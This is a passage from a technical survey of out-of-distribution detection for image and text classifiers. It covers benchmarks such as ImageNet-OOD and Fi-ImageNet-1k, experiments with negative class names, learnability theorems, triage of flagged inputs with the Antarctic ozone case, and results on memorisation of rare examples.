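Even with known objects removed, if the unknown images come from another source, a detector might react to the camera, framing or style and be scored as detecting a new class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to prevent this by taking unknown images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come.

They removed the known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as part of a category it had learned. For instance, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", so it is unclear whether a cat is unknown to it. After 20 hours choosing classes by hand and 6 hours reviewing images, they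 had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

To compare the effects of new classes and new styles, researchers used ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet image, measured with a separate network that wasn't trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, newer scores such as energy, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a change of class. On new classes alone, these scores hardly improved on the softmax baseline.

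Yang and colleagues attribute the newer scores' gains on older tests to how those scores treat known-class images that the classifier mislabels. The softmax baseline tends to flag these images, which an OOD test counts as false alarms, while the newer scores tend to accept them. Accepting them is better for finding new classes but worse for catching wrong labels.

ImageNet-OOD leaves out everything that WordNet lists under "organism", because the categories for living things overlap in confusing ways ("herbivore" isn't linked to "cattle", for instance). This is an important gap, since the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a detector can spot a fox among dogs.

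### Unknowns inside ImageNet itself

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set on which EVA02-L did so badly, fills some of that gap, since 58% of its images show animals. They come from ImageNet's own validation set, where the original labels were wrong. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. It marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues checked them in three stages:

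1. Two trained annotators examined each image independently. They had a description from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of known classes often confused with the original one. They judged the image unknown, known or ambiguous, and had to name the object in order to call it unknown.
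2. If the two verdicts agreed, they were final.
3. If not, a third annotator joined them to review the image. Without unanimous agreement, it counted as ambiguous.

They accepted 655 images as unknown, found a known class in 962 and left 980 as ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as belonging to no class, they confirmed only 205 and found a known object in 197. Even people who have studied the class list can't reliably tell which images fall outside it.

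The 655 images show 522 different things, and a little over half are close relatives of their original label. One is a tayra labelled as a weasel, and another is a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Others are more distant, such as a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

These images were collected the same way as the familiar ones, so style and resolution are of little help in telling them apart. They also weren't chosen to target a particular network, whereas ImageNet-O consists of images that had fooled a ResNet-50. The best FPR@95 on ImageNet-O is 69.2% for ResNet-50 but only 18.0% for EVA02-L.

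The table shows FPR@95 for all eight supervised networks. "Best" again means the lowest of the 21 detectors.

| Network | NINCO, best | Fi-ImageNet-1k, softmax baseline | Fi-ImageNet-1k, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 78.0% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3% | 79.1% | 68.7% |
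| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 80.2% | 64.4% |

Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best for six of the eight networks, which supports normalising features. But moving from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cut the miss rate by 42.5 percentage points on NINCO and by only 15.2 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. None of 22 further networks had a miss rate below 64.4%. These figures are also optimistic, because picking the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results amounts to tuning on the test unknowns.

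EVA02-L missed 65% of the unknowns in this set, but that rate can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. Every image had already passed a human check as a member of a known class, so the unknowns were ones that had fooled people. The work is a preprint, and Rozumnyi and colleagues plan to release the images only once a journal or conference accepts it, so outsiders can't yet check the labels.

With only 655 images, chance might seem a problem. If a detector's true miss rate is p and the test has n independent images, the standard error of the measured rate is

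√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.65 × 0.35/655) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

The 95% margin is therefore about 3.7 points either way. ImageNet-1K-OOD, the next hardest set for EVA02-L, is 16.8 points lower, so chance can't explain the difference. But the best two detectors for a given network are never more than 2.8 points apart, which is too close to say confidently which is better. The test also has barely more than one image per class, so it can't give useful results for each class.

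The two hardest sets also show that choosing between tests or detectors by AUROC alone can hide large differences in performance at a given threshold. With the best detector for each set, EVA02-L has a slightly better AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-1K-OOD (0.842 against 0.833) but a much worse FPR@95 (65.0% against 48.2%). A likely reason is that ImageNet-1K-OOD includes known objects, which get high scores and lower the AUROC, while more of the unknowns in Fi-ImageNet-1k score only a little above the threshold.

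### Are the names missing, or the features?

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models that weren't trained specifically on ImageNet. For each model, they kept the known names fixed and changed only the negative names.

For one list, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that are easily confused with each known class but don't belong to it. After removing known names and duplicates, they had about 19,600 names. For another, they used the 522 true names of the unknown objects, which no real system would have. The table compares FPR@95 for an older model and a newer one, and includes the average of all eight models.

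| Negative names | Number of names | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0 | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| WordNet, chosen as in NegLabel | 5,000 | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, EOE method | 500 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4, 20 per known class | about 19,600 | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| WordNet and 20 per class | about 24,600 | 71.7% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
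| True names | 522 | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

NegLabel favors words far in meaning from the known classes, so it tends to miss names like "tayra" that are close to them. Asking for close relatives of each class works much better, but still falls far short of using the true names. Since SigLIP2-g's features are the same in every row, they must already contain enough information to separate most of these objects from the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features are good enough and that the missing names limit detection.

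That seems right for SigLIP2-g, but less so for CLIP-B/16, which still accepts a third of the unknowns when it has their names. The true-name result also overstates how good the features are, for two reasons. First, annotators accepted only objects they could name, with help from AI models, so objects that no model can identify probably ended up among the ambiguous images. Second, the list of true names has no distractors. A real list would also need thousands of names for near unknowns that never turn up, and each could match a familiar image and cause a false alarm.

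Adding more generated names may make detection worse. When the researchers merged ten rounds of generated names, giving about 74 per known class, the average FPR@95 rose from around 59% to 60.9%. Adding the true names to the 19,600 generated ones would show how much of the gap comes from missing names and how much from distractors.

The best list of names also depends on the unknown inputs. On the iNaturalist plants, WordNet's names gave an average FPR@95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the 20 names per class. On NINCO, combining the two lists worked best, at 40.7%. A team that doesn't know which unknowns to expect would do well to use both lists, even though WordNet's names don't help on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

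### Objects, texts and open-ended questions

An object detector, such as one in a car, has to find objects in a scene before it can label them, so there is another way for a test to go wrong. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the standard test for unknown objects. In that test, a detector trained on everyday photographs or driving scenes draws boxes on images that supposedly contain no known objects, and an OOD score should flag those boxes. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables, both known classes, in the images.

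A worse problem is that the evaluation ignores objects the detector doesn't draw a box around. A standard detector trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the images from one of the unknown sets. Suppose a score flags 90% of the images that do get a box. The published result would suggest a 10% miss rate, but the system would have flagged only 0.41 × 0.9 = 37% of all the images. In driving, failing to detect an unknown object can be as dangerous as mistaking it for a car.

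Montoya and colleagues removed the overlaps and added measures that count ignored objects. They found that detectors locate near unknowns more easily than far ones, but also mistake near unknowns for known objects more often. The driving part of the test still uses general photographs for its unknowns, so it doesn't test how a detector handles strange objects on real roads.

Tests on text can also fail to separate a new category from a new source. This may be why, when Barkley and colleagues tested the global Mahalanobis score with BERT's features, it did much better at telling film reviews from other kinds of text than it did on CLINC150, where all the texts are requests to a digital assistant. The CLINC150 result is the relevant one for an assistant that has to recognise requests it can't handle.

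Some tests use the term "OOD" for a different problem. *OODBench* tests vision-language models on 40,000 image-category pairs. It counts an object as OOD, even if its category is common, when the object is a minor part of the scene, is unrelated to the main subject, or has an unusual form. A small dog at the edge of a street scene could therefore count, although in this report's terms it is an ordinary dog or, at most, a rare case.

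The right response also differs. OODBench's questions test whether a model can recognise, count and reason about the object, so a model that refused to answer would fail. A poor result shows that a model overlooks familiar things in unfamiliar settings, but not whether it would notice a kind of object it had never seen.

The benchmark's makers selected the pairs using models similar to CLIP. Pairs that were hard for several of these models to match went into a "hard" group, pairs that were hard for only some of them went into a "simple" group, and people checked the results. All ten vision-language models tested performed worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones. Some of that drop follows from the selection, since models trained in similar ways are likely to do poorly on the same images.

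## Errors that a better score does not remove

Even the best detectors accepted most of the unknown images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no score will fix this problem as long as it relies on a classifier trained only on the known classes. It is an ICML position paper, but much of its argument rests on experiments.

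A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distance scores instead measure how far the input's features are from the training features, and logit scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose. These scores work at all because unfamiliar inputs often have unusual features or uncertain labels, but they can go wrong in four ways.

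| Input | Example | Score that fails |
|---|---|---|
| OOD, ordinary features | A dog, for a network that knows only cats, aeroplanes and trucks | Distance and logits |
| ID, unusual features | A hairless cat | Distance |
| OOD, confident label | A dog that a car-and-truck classifier labels "truck" | Logits |
| ID, uncertain label | A photograph of a cat and a dog together | Softmax |

### When the features don't separate the unknown

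Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but when they used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs, AUROC was only 0.537. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. Logit scores can't help here, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

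Three classes make an extreme case, so they also measured the overlap in four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers:

1. Compute the features of ImageNet images and of images from an unfamiliar set (ImageNet-OOD, Textures or iNaturalist).
2. Train a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate the two groups, using labelled examples of both.
3. Measure the oracle's AUROC on new examples, and count whatever it lacks to reach 1 as irreducible error.

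If an oracle detector, which is trained on the unknowns, has an AUROC of 0.92, the irreducible error is 0.08. No real detector has that training, and even the oracle couldn't fully separate known from unknown inputs on the harder sets.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a linear oracle can fail to separate inputs that a distance score separates well. If two known classes cluster tightly around −3 and 3 on a single feature and the unknowns lie around 0, a linear ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates them almost perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier has many more ways to divide the data, so the estimate is probably reasonable. But it applies only to the features of one trained network, and different training could produce better features.

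The second source of error is that the detector has no information about which features separate unknowns from ID inputs. Suppose ID features vary independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the unknowns differ only by a shift of 4 in one direction. The average squared distance from the centre is 100 for ID inputs and 116 for the unknowns, but the standard deviation within each group is about 15, so AUROC is only about 0.77. Measuring distance only along the shifted direction would raise AUROC to 0.995, while choosing any one of the other 99 would lower it to 0.5.

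Li and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions of variation in ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This improved AUROC by over 10 points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

The choice of directions did not transfer to other datasets. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using ID data alone. With the transformers, they did little or no better than the plain distance on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes did worse.

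Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 networks and found that the kind of unknown input accounted for about 34% of the variation in AUROC across networks, detectors and test sets.

### When the labels are uncertain for other reasons

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. Several labels fit such a photograph, so a classifier may be uncertain which to choose even though the photograph is in-distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and tested whether logit scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

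The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar image gets a confident label. On the "striped" class in Textures, all the logit scores performed at about chance level. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as it had for real trucks.

Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, the softmax baseline had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The averages for maximum logit, entropy and energy were also above 60%. The table shows FPR@95 in percent for four of the networks.

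| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

These rates are high, but they vary too much between networks for their average to describe a fixed limit. About a quarter of the Textures images also contain known objects, which makes the results on that dataset look worse than they are. ImageNet-OOD is better evidence because its makers removed such overlaps.

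Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used two unfamiliar datasets: SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which consists of questions and Wikipedia text. On SNLI, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than random scores would give. For QNLI, they report 83% to 88% in their table but over 92% in their main text.

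The SNLI result is weak evidence for their argument. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so a change to image captions is a covariate shift. A system that handles it correctly should accept those sentences.

### Testing the usual remedies

Combining features and logits helps only if the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues rescaled the Mahalanobis and softmax scores and added them. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. If a network gives dogs and cats the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so no combination of the two can separate them.

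Outlier exposure changes the features, but it can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without TIN-597, the set of outliers used in OpenOOD v1.5. With the outliers, detection improved on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But accuracy fell by over 10% on covariate-shifted versions of the known classes, including corrupted images (such as the blurred cat) and photographs from other collections.

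This loss of accuracy is serious for any system that has to work with new cameras or in new hospitals. The experiment averaged three training runs of one type of network with one outlier set, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems. A team that uses outlier exposure should measure accuracy on shifted images as well as detection.

An extra class for unknowns depends even more directly on the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. However, the experiment used only two outlier classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure needs varied examples, and an extra class probably does too, so the result is little evidence about an extra class trained on thousands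 of different things.

Bayesian methods and ensemble disagreement both measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, even though inputs from an unseen category, such as foxes, remain as unfamiliar as before.

Suppose a two-class model gives a fox an average logit of 4 for "dog" over "cat", with a variance v of 400/n after n training examples. A standard approximation divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before converting it to a probability. The probability of "dog" is then 0.73 after 10 examples, 0.92 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. A model that ignores the uncertainty in its weights also gives 0.98, to two decimal places.

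Li and colleagues found this pattern in a Bayesian final layer trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier. The argument is less conclusive for a whole network. If a feature is always zero on familiar inputs, more familiar data can't determine its weight, so an unfamiliar input that activates it can still produce high epistemic uncertainty. But this wouldn't help detect a fox that activates only the dog features.

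Changing the training loss doesn't seem to help much either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares the usual cross-entropy loss with three alternatives, based on class prototypes, distances between examples, and ranking. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC on near and far unknowns, although the others were competitive in some settings. The experiments used only ResNet-18, but all four losses train the model on the known classes, so none directly encourages features that separate dogs from foxes.

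Larger models and more varied training data improve the features, but slowly on the hardest tests. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks and found that even the largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six scores remained below the oracle for every network. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the softmax score generally performed better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 75%. Above that, results depended more on the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well, but the images in ImageNet-OOD come from that collection, so the "unknown" classes were not new to those networks.

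### Why a better density model can detect worse

A generative model of the familiar data avoids the classifier's problem, but it estimates only p_I(x). A detector also needs p_O(x) to compute the likelihood ratio p_O(x)/p_I(x) in the cost rule for unknown inputs.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD data from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and an adjustable centre μ. It fits the ID data best at μ = 0, but detects the OOD data best as μ approaches negative infinity. The model then ranks larger numbers as more likely to be OOD, which is right when all the OOD data are on the right.

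The next table adds a case they don't discuss, in which the unknowns are centred at −2 instead. The second column shows how far the average log-likelihood on familiar data falls below its best value.

| Centre of the model | Loss of fit | AUROC, unknowns at 2 | AUROC, unknowns at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Infinitely far left | Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

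The badly fitted models detect unknowns better than the accurate model only if the unknowns are on the expected side. The accurate model is a sensible choice when nobody knows which side they will come from. So the example shows that better density estimation doesn't always improve detection, but it doesn't give a team without OOD data a reason to prefer a worse model.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, which they fitted to a ResNet-50's features. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, partly because it could reconstruct noisy textures it had never trained on.

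It is also hard to decide how much detail the density should include. Suppose half the training photographs show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of every breed assigns each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed. This difference is useless for detecting other animals, and modeling only "cat" and "dog" would work better for that purpose.

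Typicality tests require a similar choice. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, a test based on distance from the centre flags the centre itself, but a test based on the average of the coordinates accepts it, because that average is near zero for most samples. Li and colleagues conclude that someone must decide which differences count before a density model can be useful.

### What can't be learned from familiar data

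The experiments leave open whether some cleverer algorithm could succeed with ID data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper in which they answered that question with proofs. The algorithm sees only labelled ID examples. The test data then mix ID and OOD inputs in unknown proportions, and the risk to minimise is

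risk = (1 − π) × error on ID inputs + π × share of OOD inputs accepted,

where π is again the share of inputs that are OOD. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest that any detector of the chosen type could reach as the number of examples grows. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

If ID and OOD inputs can overlap, and nothing else limits what they look like, detection isn't learnable. Suppose 10% of pet photographs and 10% of fox photographs are indistinguishable close-ups of ginger fur, and every other photograph is easy to classify. If foxes make up 10% of the inputs, accepting the close-ups adds 0.01 to the risk and flagging them adds 0.09. If foxes make up 90%, the two figures are reversed. The training data contain no foxes and are the same in both cases, so an algorithm without other information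 must treat the close-ups the same way in both. In one of the two cases, its risk will be 0.08 above the minimum, however many pet photographs it was trained on.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. Suppose ID inputs are A or B equally often, and OOD inputs are either all A or all B. Ranking A as more likely to be OOD gives the best possible AUROC, 0.75, if the OOD inputs are all A, but only 0.25 if they are all B. Any fixed ranking averages 0.5 across the two cases.

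Detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Suppose a million possible inputs are split at random, half ID and half OOD. After seeing 1,000 ID examples, a detector that accepts only those would flag about 99.8% of later ID inputs. Accepting any unseen input would be a guess, since about half of them are OOD.

With five million examples, the detector would have seen almost every ID input and could remember them. This is why detection is learnable in principle when the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues prove that, for the standard neural networks they analyse, having finitely many possible inputs is both necessary and sufficient for learnability when the only restriction is that ID and OOD data don't overlap. Digital images meet this condition, but that doesn't help in practice, because even an 8 × 8 image with 16 shades of grey has 16⁶⁴, or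 about 10⁷⁷, possible versions.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by showing that it holds even without Fang and colleagues' assumption that the detector's flexibility is limited. It also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a type of detector would suffice if it could reach zero risk and was simple enough for ordinary learning. If the only assumption is that the two kinds of data don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of OOD inputs. With 10% OOD inputs, that bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 from accepting every input.

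### What makes detection learnable

In the cases where detection is impossible, the unknown inputs can be almost anywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri show that modest restrictions can make detection possible. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a number of examples calculated in advance is enough for every permitted case, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number of examples it needs has no fixed limit.

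| What we know about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and either density changes smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
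| As above, and ID inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

A simple nearest-neighbour detector works under the condition in the second row. If every OOD input is more than 1 unit from the ID region, the system can accept everything within 1 unit of a training example without ever accepting an OOD input. False alarms disappear as the training examples fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues also show that k-nearest-neighbour detection eventually succeeds if the unknowns are far enough away, the input space is bounded, and the known classes are learnable.

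The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. Suppose the ID region is a cube with sides of 10 units. To guarantee coverage, we can divide it into smaller cubes whose longest diagonal is at most 1 unit, then collect examples until each contains at least one. This takes 225 small squares in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ small cubes in ten. Real features vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, so practical detectors can do much better than this worst case.

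The third row is more encouraging for near-OOD inputs because it doesn't require a gap between ID and OOD data. If the density of foxes falls smoothly to zero at the edge of their region, only a few foxes can lie very close to a pet. A system that accepts only a small enough area around each training example then lets few foxes through. This result partly answers a question Fang and colleagues left open, which is whether near-OOD detection is feasible. But the method requires knowing how smooth the density of foxes is, and ID data can't establish that.

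### How much of the argument survives

These theorems concern guarantees over whole sets of possible unknowns, so they don't imply that a particular detector will miss a particular fox. It also follows from logic that logits can't separate inputs with identical features, but how often real networks produce such features has to be measured. The figures from Li and colleagues apply to the networks and test sets they used.

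*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects the two with a bound for networks that keep little information beyond what separates their classes. The difference between the nearest-neighbour scores of ID and OOD inputs is at most

L × ε + 4L × τ².

Here ε is the difference between ID and OOD features in the directions that separate the known classes, τ² limits the average squared length of the features in all other directions, and L is the maximum rate at which the score can change. If L = 1 and both ε and τ² are 0.01, the bound is 0.05, so the ID scores would have to move by at most 0.05 on average to match the OOD scores.

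A small bound makes overlap likely but doesn't prove that detection fails. If every ID input scores 0.01 and every OOD input scores 0.02, the scores differ by only 0.01 but AUROC is 1. The bound is most worrying when ID scores ordinarily vary by much more than 0.05.

Some errors that appear irreducible come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark included one of the training classes in its "unknown" set. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so a very low AUROC is a reason to check the test data before blaming the features. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and on another set of tests it also finds a gap between an oracle and detectors without OOD labels.

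Stronger pretrained models also weaken the argument. Training only on cats and dogs doesn't reward a classifier for learning about foxes, but pretraining on images from the web does. Pretraining also changes the setting of the learnability theorems, because the detector's information no longer comes only from ID examples. Barkley and colleagues' results with frozen features confirm that near-OOD detection doesn't always fail.

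For strong pretrained models, finding the relevant information may be a bigger problem than learning it. Li and colleagues gained over 10 points by using the unknowns to choose feature directions, and Rozumnyi and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they gave vision-language models the unknown objects' true names. In both cases, the features already contained information that the usual scores didn't use. A team with such a model may therefore gain more from collecting examples or names of likely unknowns than from trying another score on the same features.

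## Deciding whether a flagged input is an error, a rare case or a new category

A flag shows only that an input's score crossed a threshold. The input may be an ordinary photograph, a damaged file, a rare case such as a hairless cat, or a new category such as a fox, and each needs a different response. Sorting flagged inputs takes work, but they are the most direct source of real examples of what a classifier hasn't learned.

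### A triage procedure

These steps run roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Check the sensor and the file. See whether the file opens properly, whether other images from the same camera look normal, and whether the flags began after a repair or a software update.
2. Look for similar inputs among those flagged earlier, and note which cameras, places and dates they came from.
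3. Compare the input with the known classes, using its nearest stored examples and the classifier's top few guesses.
4. If the answer still isn't clear, show the input to an expert along with those examples and guesses.
5. Discard the input, store it under a known class, hold it for later, or open a new category.

| Decision | Evidence for it | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The file is damaged, or the oddity appears on only one device | The system loses a rare example or the first sign of a new category |
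| Store under a known class | An expert names the class, and similar examples don't contradict the label | Later inputs of the same kind get the wrong label |
| Hold | The input is valid but has no agreed name, or nothing else resembles it | Reviewers spend more time on it, and the classifier learns later than it could have |
| Open a category | Similar valid inputs arrive from independent sources, and the owner has a use for the label | A poorly defined class takes inputs away from the old ones |

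Repeats are good evidence that an input isn't a one-off. Suppose two unrelated flagged inputs look alike 0.5% of the time. By chance, a given flagged input would then match an average of 0.5 of the next 100, and would match five or more only about once in 6,000 tries. But a scratched lens also produces repeats, so their source matters. Five similar smudges from one camera suggest that it needs repair. Repeats suggest a new category when they come from different sources, such as five similar foxes from five cameras.

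How much evidence a decision needs depends on the relative losses from checking and from making a mistake. If an expert's check counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongly stored label as a loss of 20 through later errors, storing an input unchecked has a lower expected loss only when the chance of a wrong label is below 5%. Held inputs also need a review date, because holding them indefinitely has the same effect as discarding them.

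### The low ozone readings over Antarctica

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA missed the ozone hole because its software threw away readings that were too low. In the version told in *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

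The software flagged those readings but kept them. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software marked values below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone, because nobody had reliably measured a value that low before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that the program relied on 21 standard ozone profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units, so it couldn't reliably process values far outside that range.

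In mid-1984, the team processed the readings from October 1983 and noticed a sudden rise in flags. Their next steps resembled the triage procedure. They suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled out a malfunction. They then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The comparison cast doubt on the satellite's readings, which were correct, because the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

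New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before Farman's paper appeared, and presented the results in August 1985.

This account comes from the people involved, although the abstract supports their dates. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, largely accepts it and attributes the delay to poor communication between research groups. In late 1983, for example, a member of the Halley team wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data. Farman was more critical, recalling in an interview quoted by a reader below Schmidt's article that the software flagged about 70% of one October's data while nobody was checking.

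In either account, the scientists could return to the readings because the software had kept them. The case also shows that a rise in flags is itself evidence. Readings outside the polar region stayed normal, which made a broken instrument less likely. When a flagged input disagrees with a trusted reference, the reference needs checking too.

### Why a single example can be worth keeping

Discarding odd examples can do harm because the inputs they represent may be common in total. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as cats of different breeds seen from different angles. He argues that these subpopulations often follow a long-tailed distribution, in which many are individually rare but together make up a large share of the data.

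His numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The table, calculated from that distribution, gives the share of new inputs by how often their kind appeared in training.

| Times the kind appeared in training | Share of new inputs |
|---|---|
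| Never | 17% |
| Once | 8% |
| Twice | 4% |
| Three times or more | 71% |

About one new input in twelve therefore belongs to a kind with a single training example. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the classifier has to guess the class of any input whose kind it hasn't learned. Ignoring all the lone examples lowers accuracy by 0.08 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. Feldman gives the same figure. Even the best classifier gets about 15% of inputs wrong, because it must guess for kinds that never appeared in the training data.

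Learning the only example of a kind helps with about one new input in 106,000 on average, but with only one in 560,000 for the rarest kind. A single example doesn't show how common its kind is, so a learner has to learn useless examples as well to be sure of learning the useful ones.

The argument assumes that the learner can't label a kind correctly without seeing an example of it. A network pretrained on millions of photographs may already recognise a hairless cat as a cat, in which case storing an example adds little. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

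### What happens when researchers remove the rare examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They measured how much a network memorises a training example as

memorisation = P(correct label when trained with the example) − P(correct label when trained without it).

If networks label a bobsled photograph correctly 90% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's memorisation value is 0.7. Measuring this directly means retraining many times without each image, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

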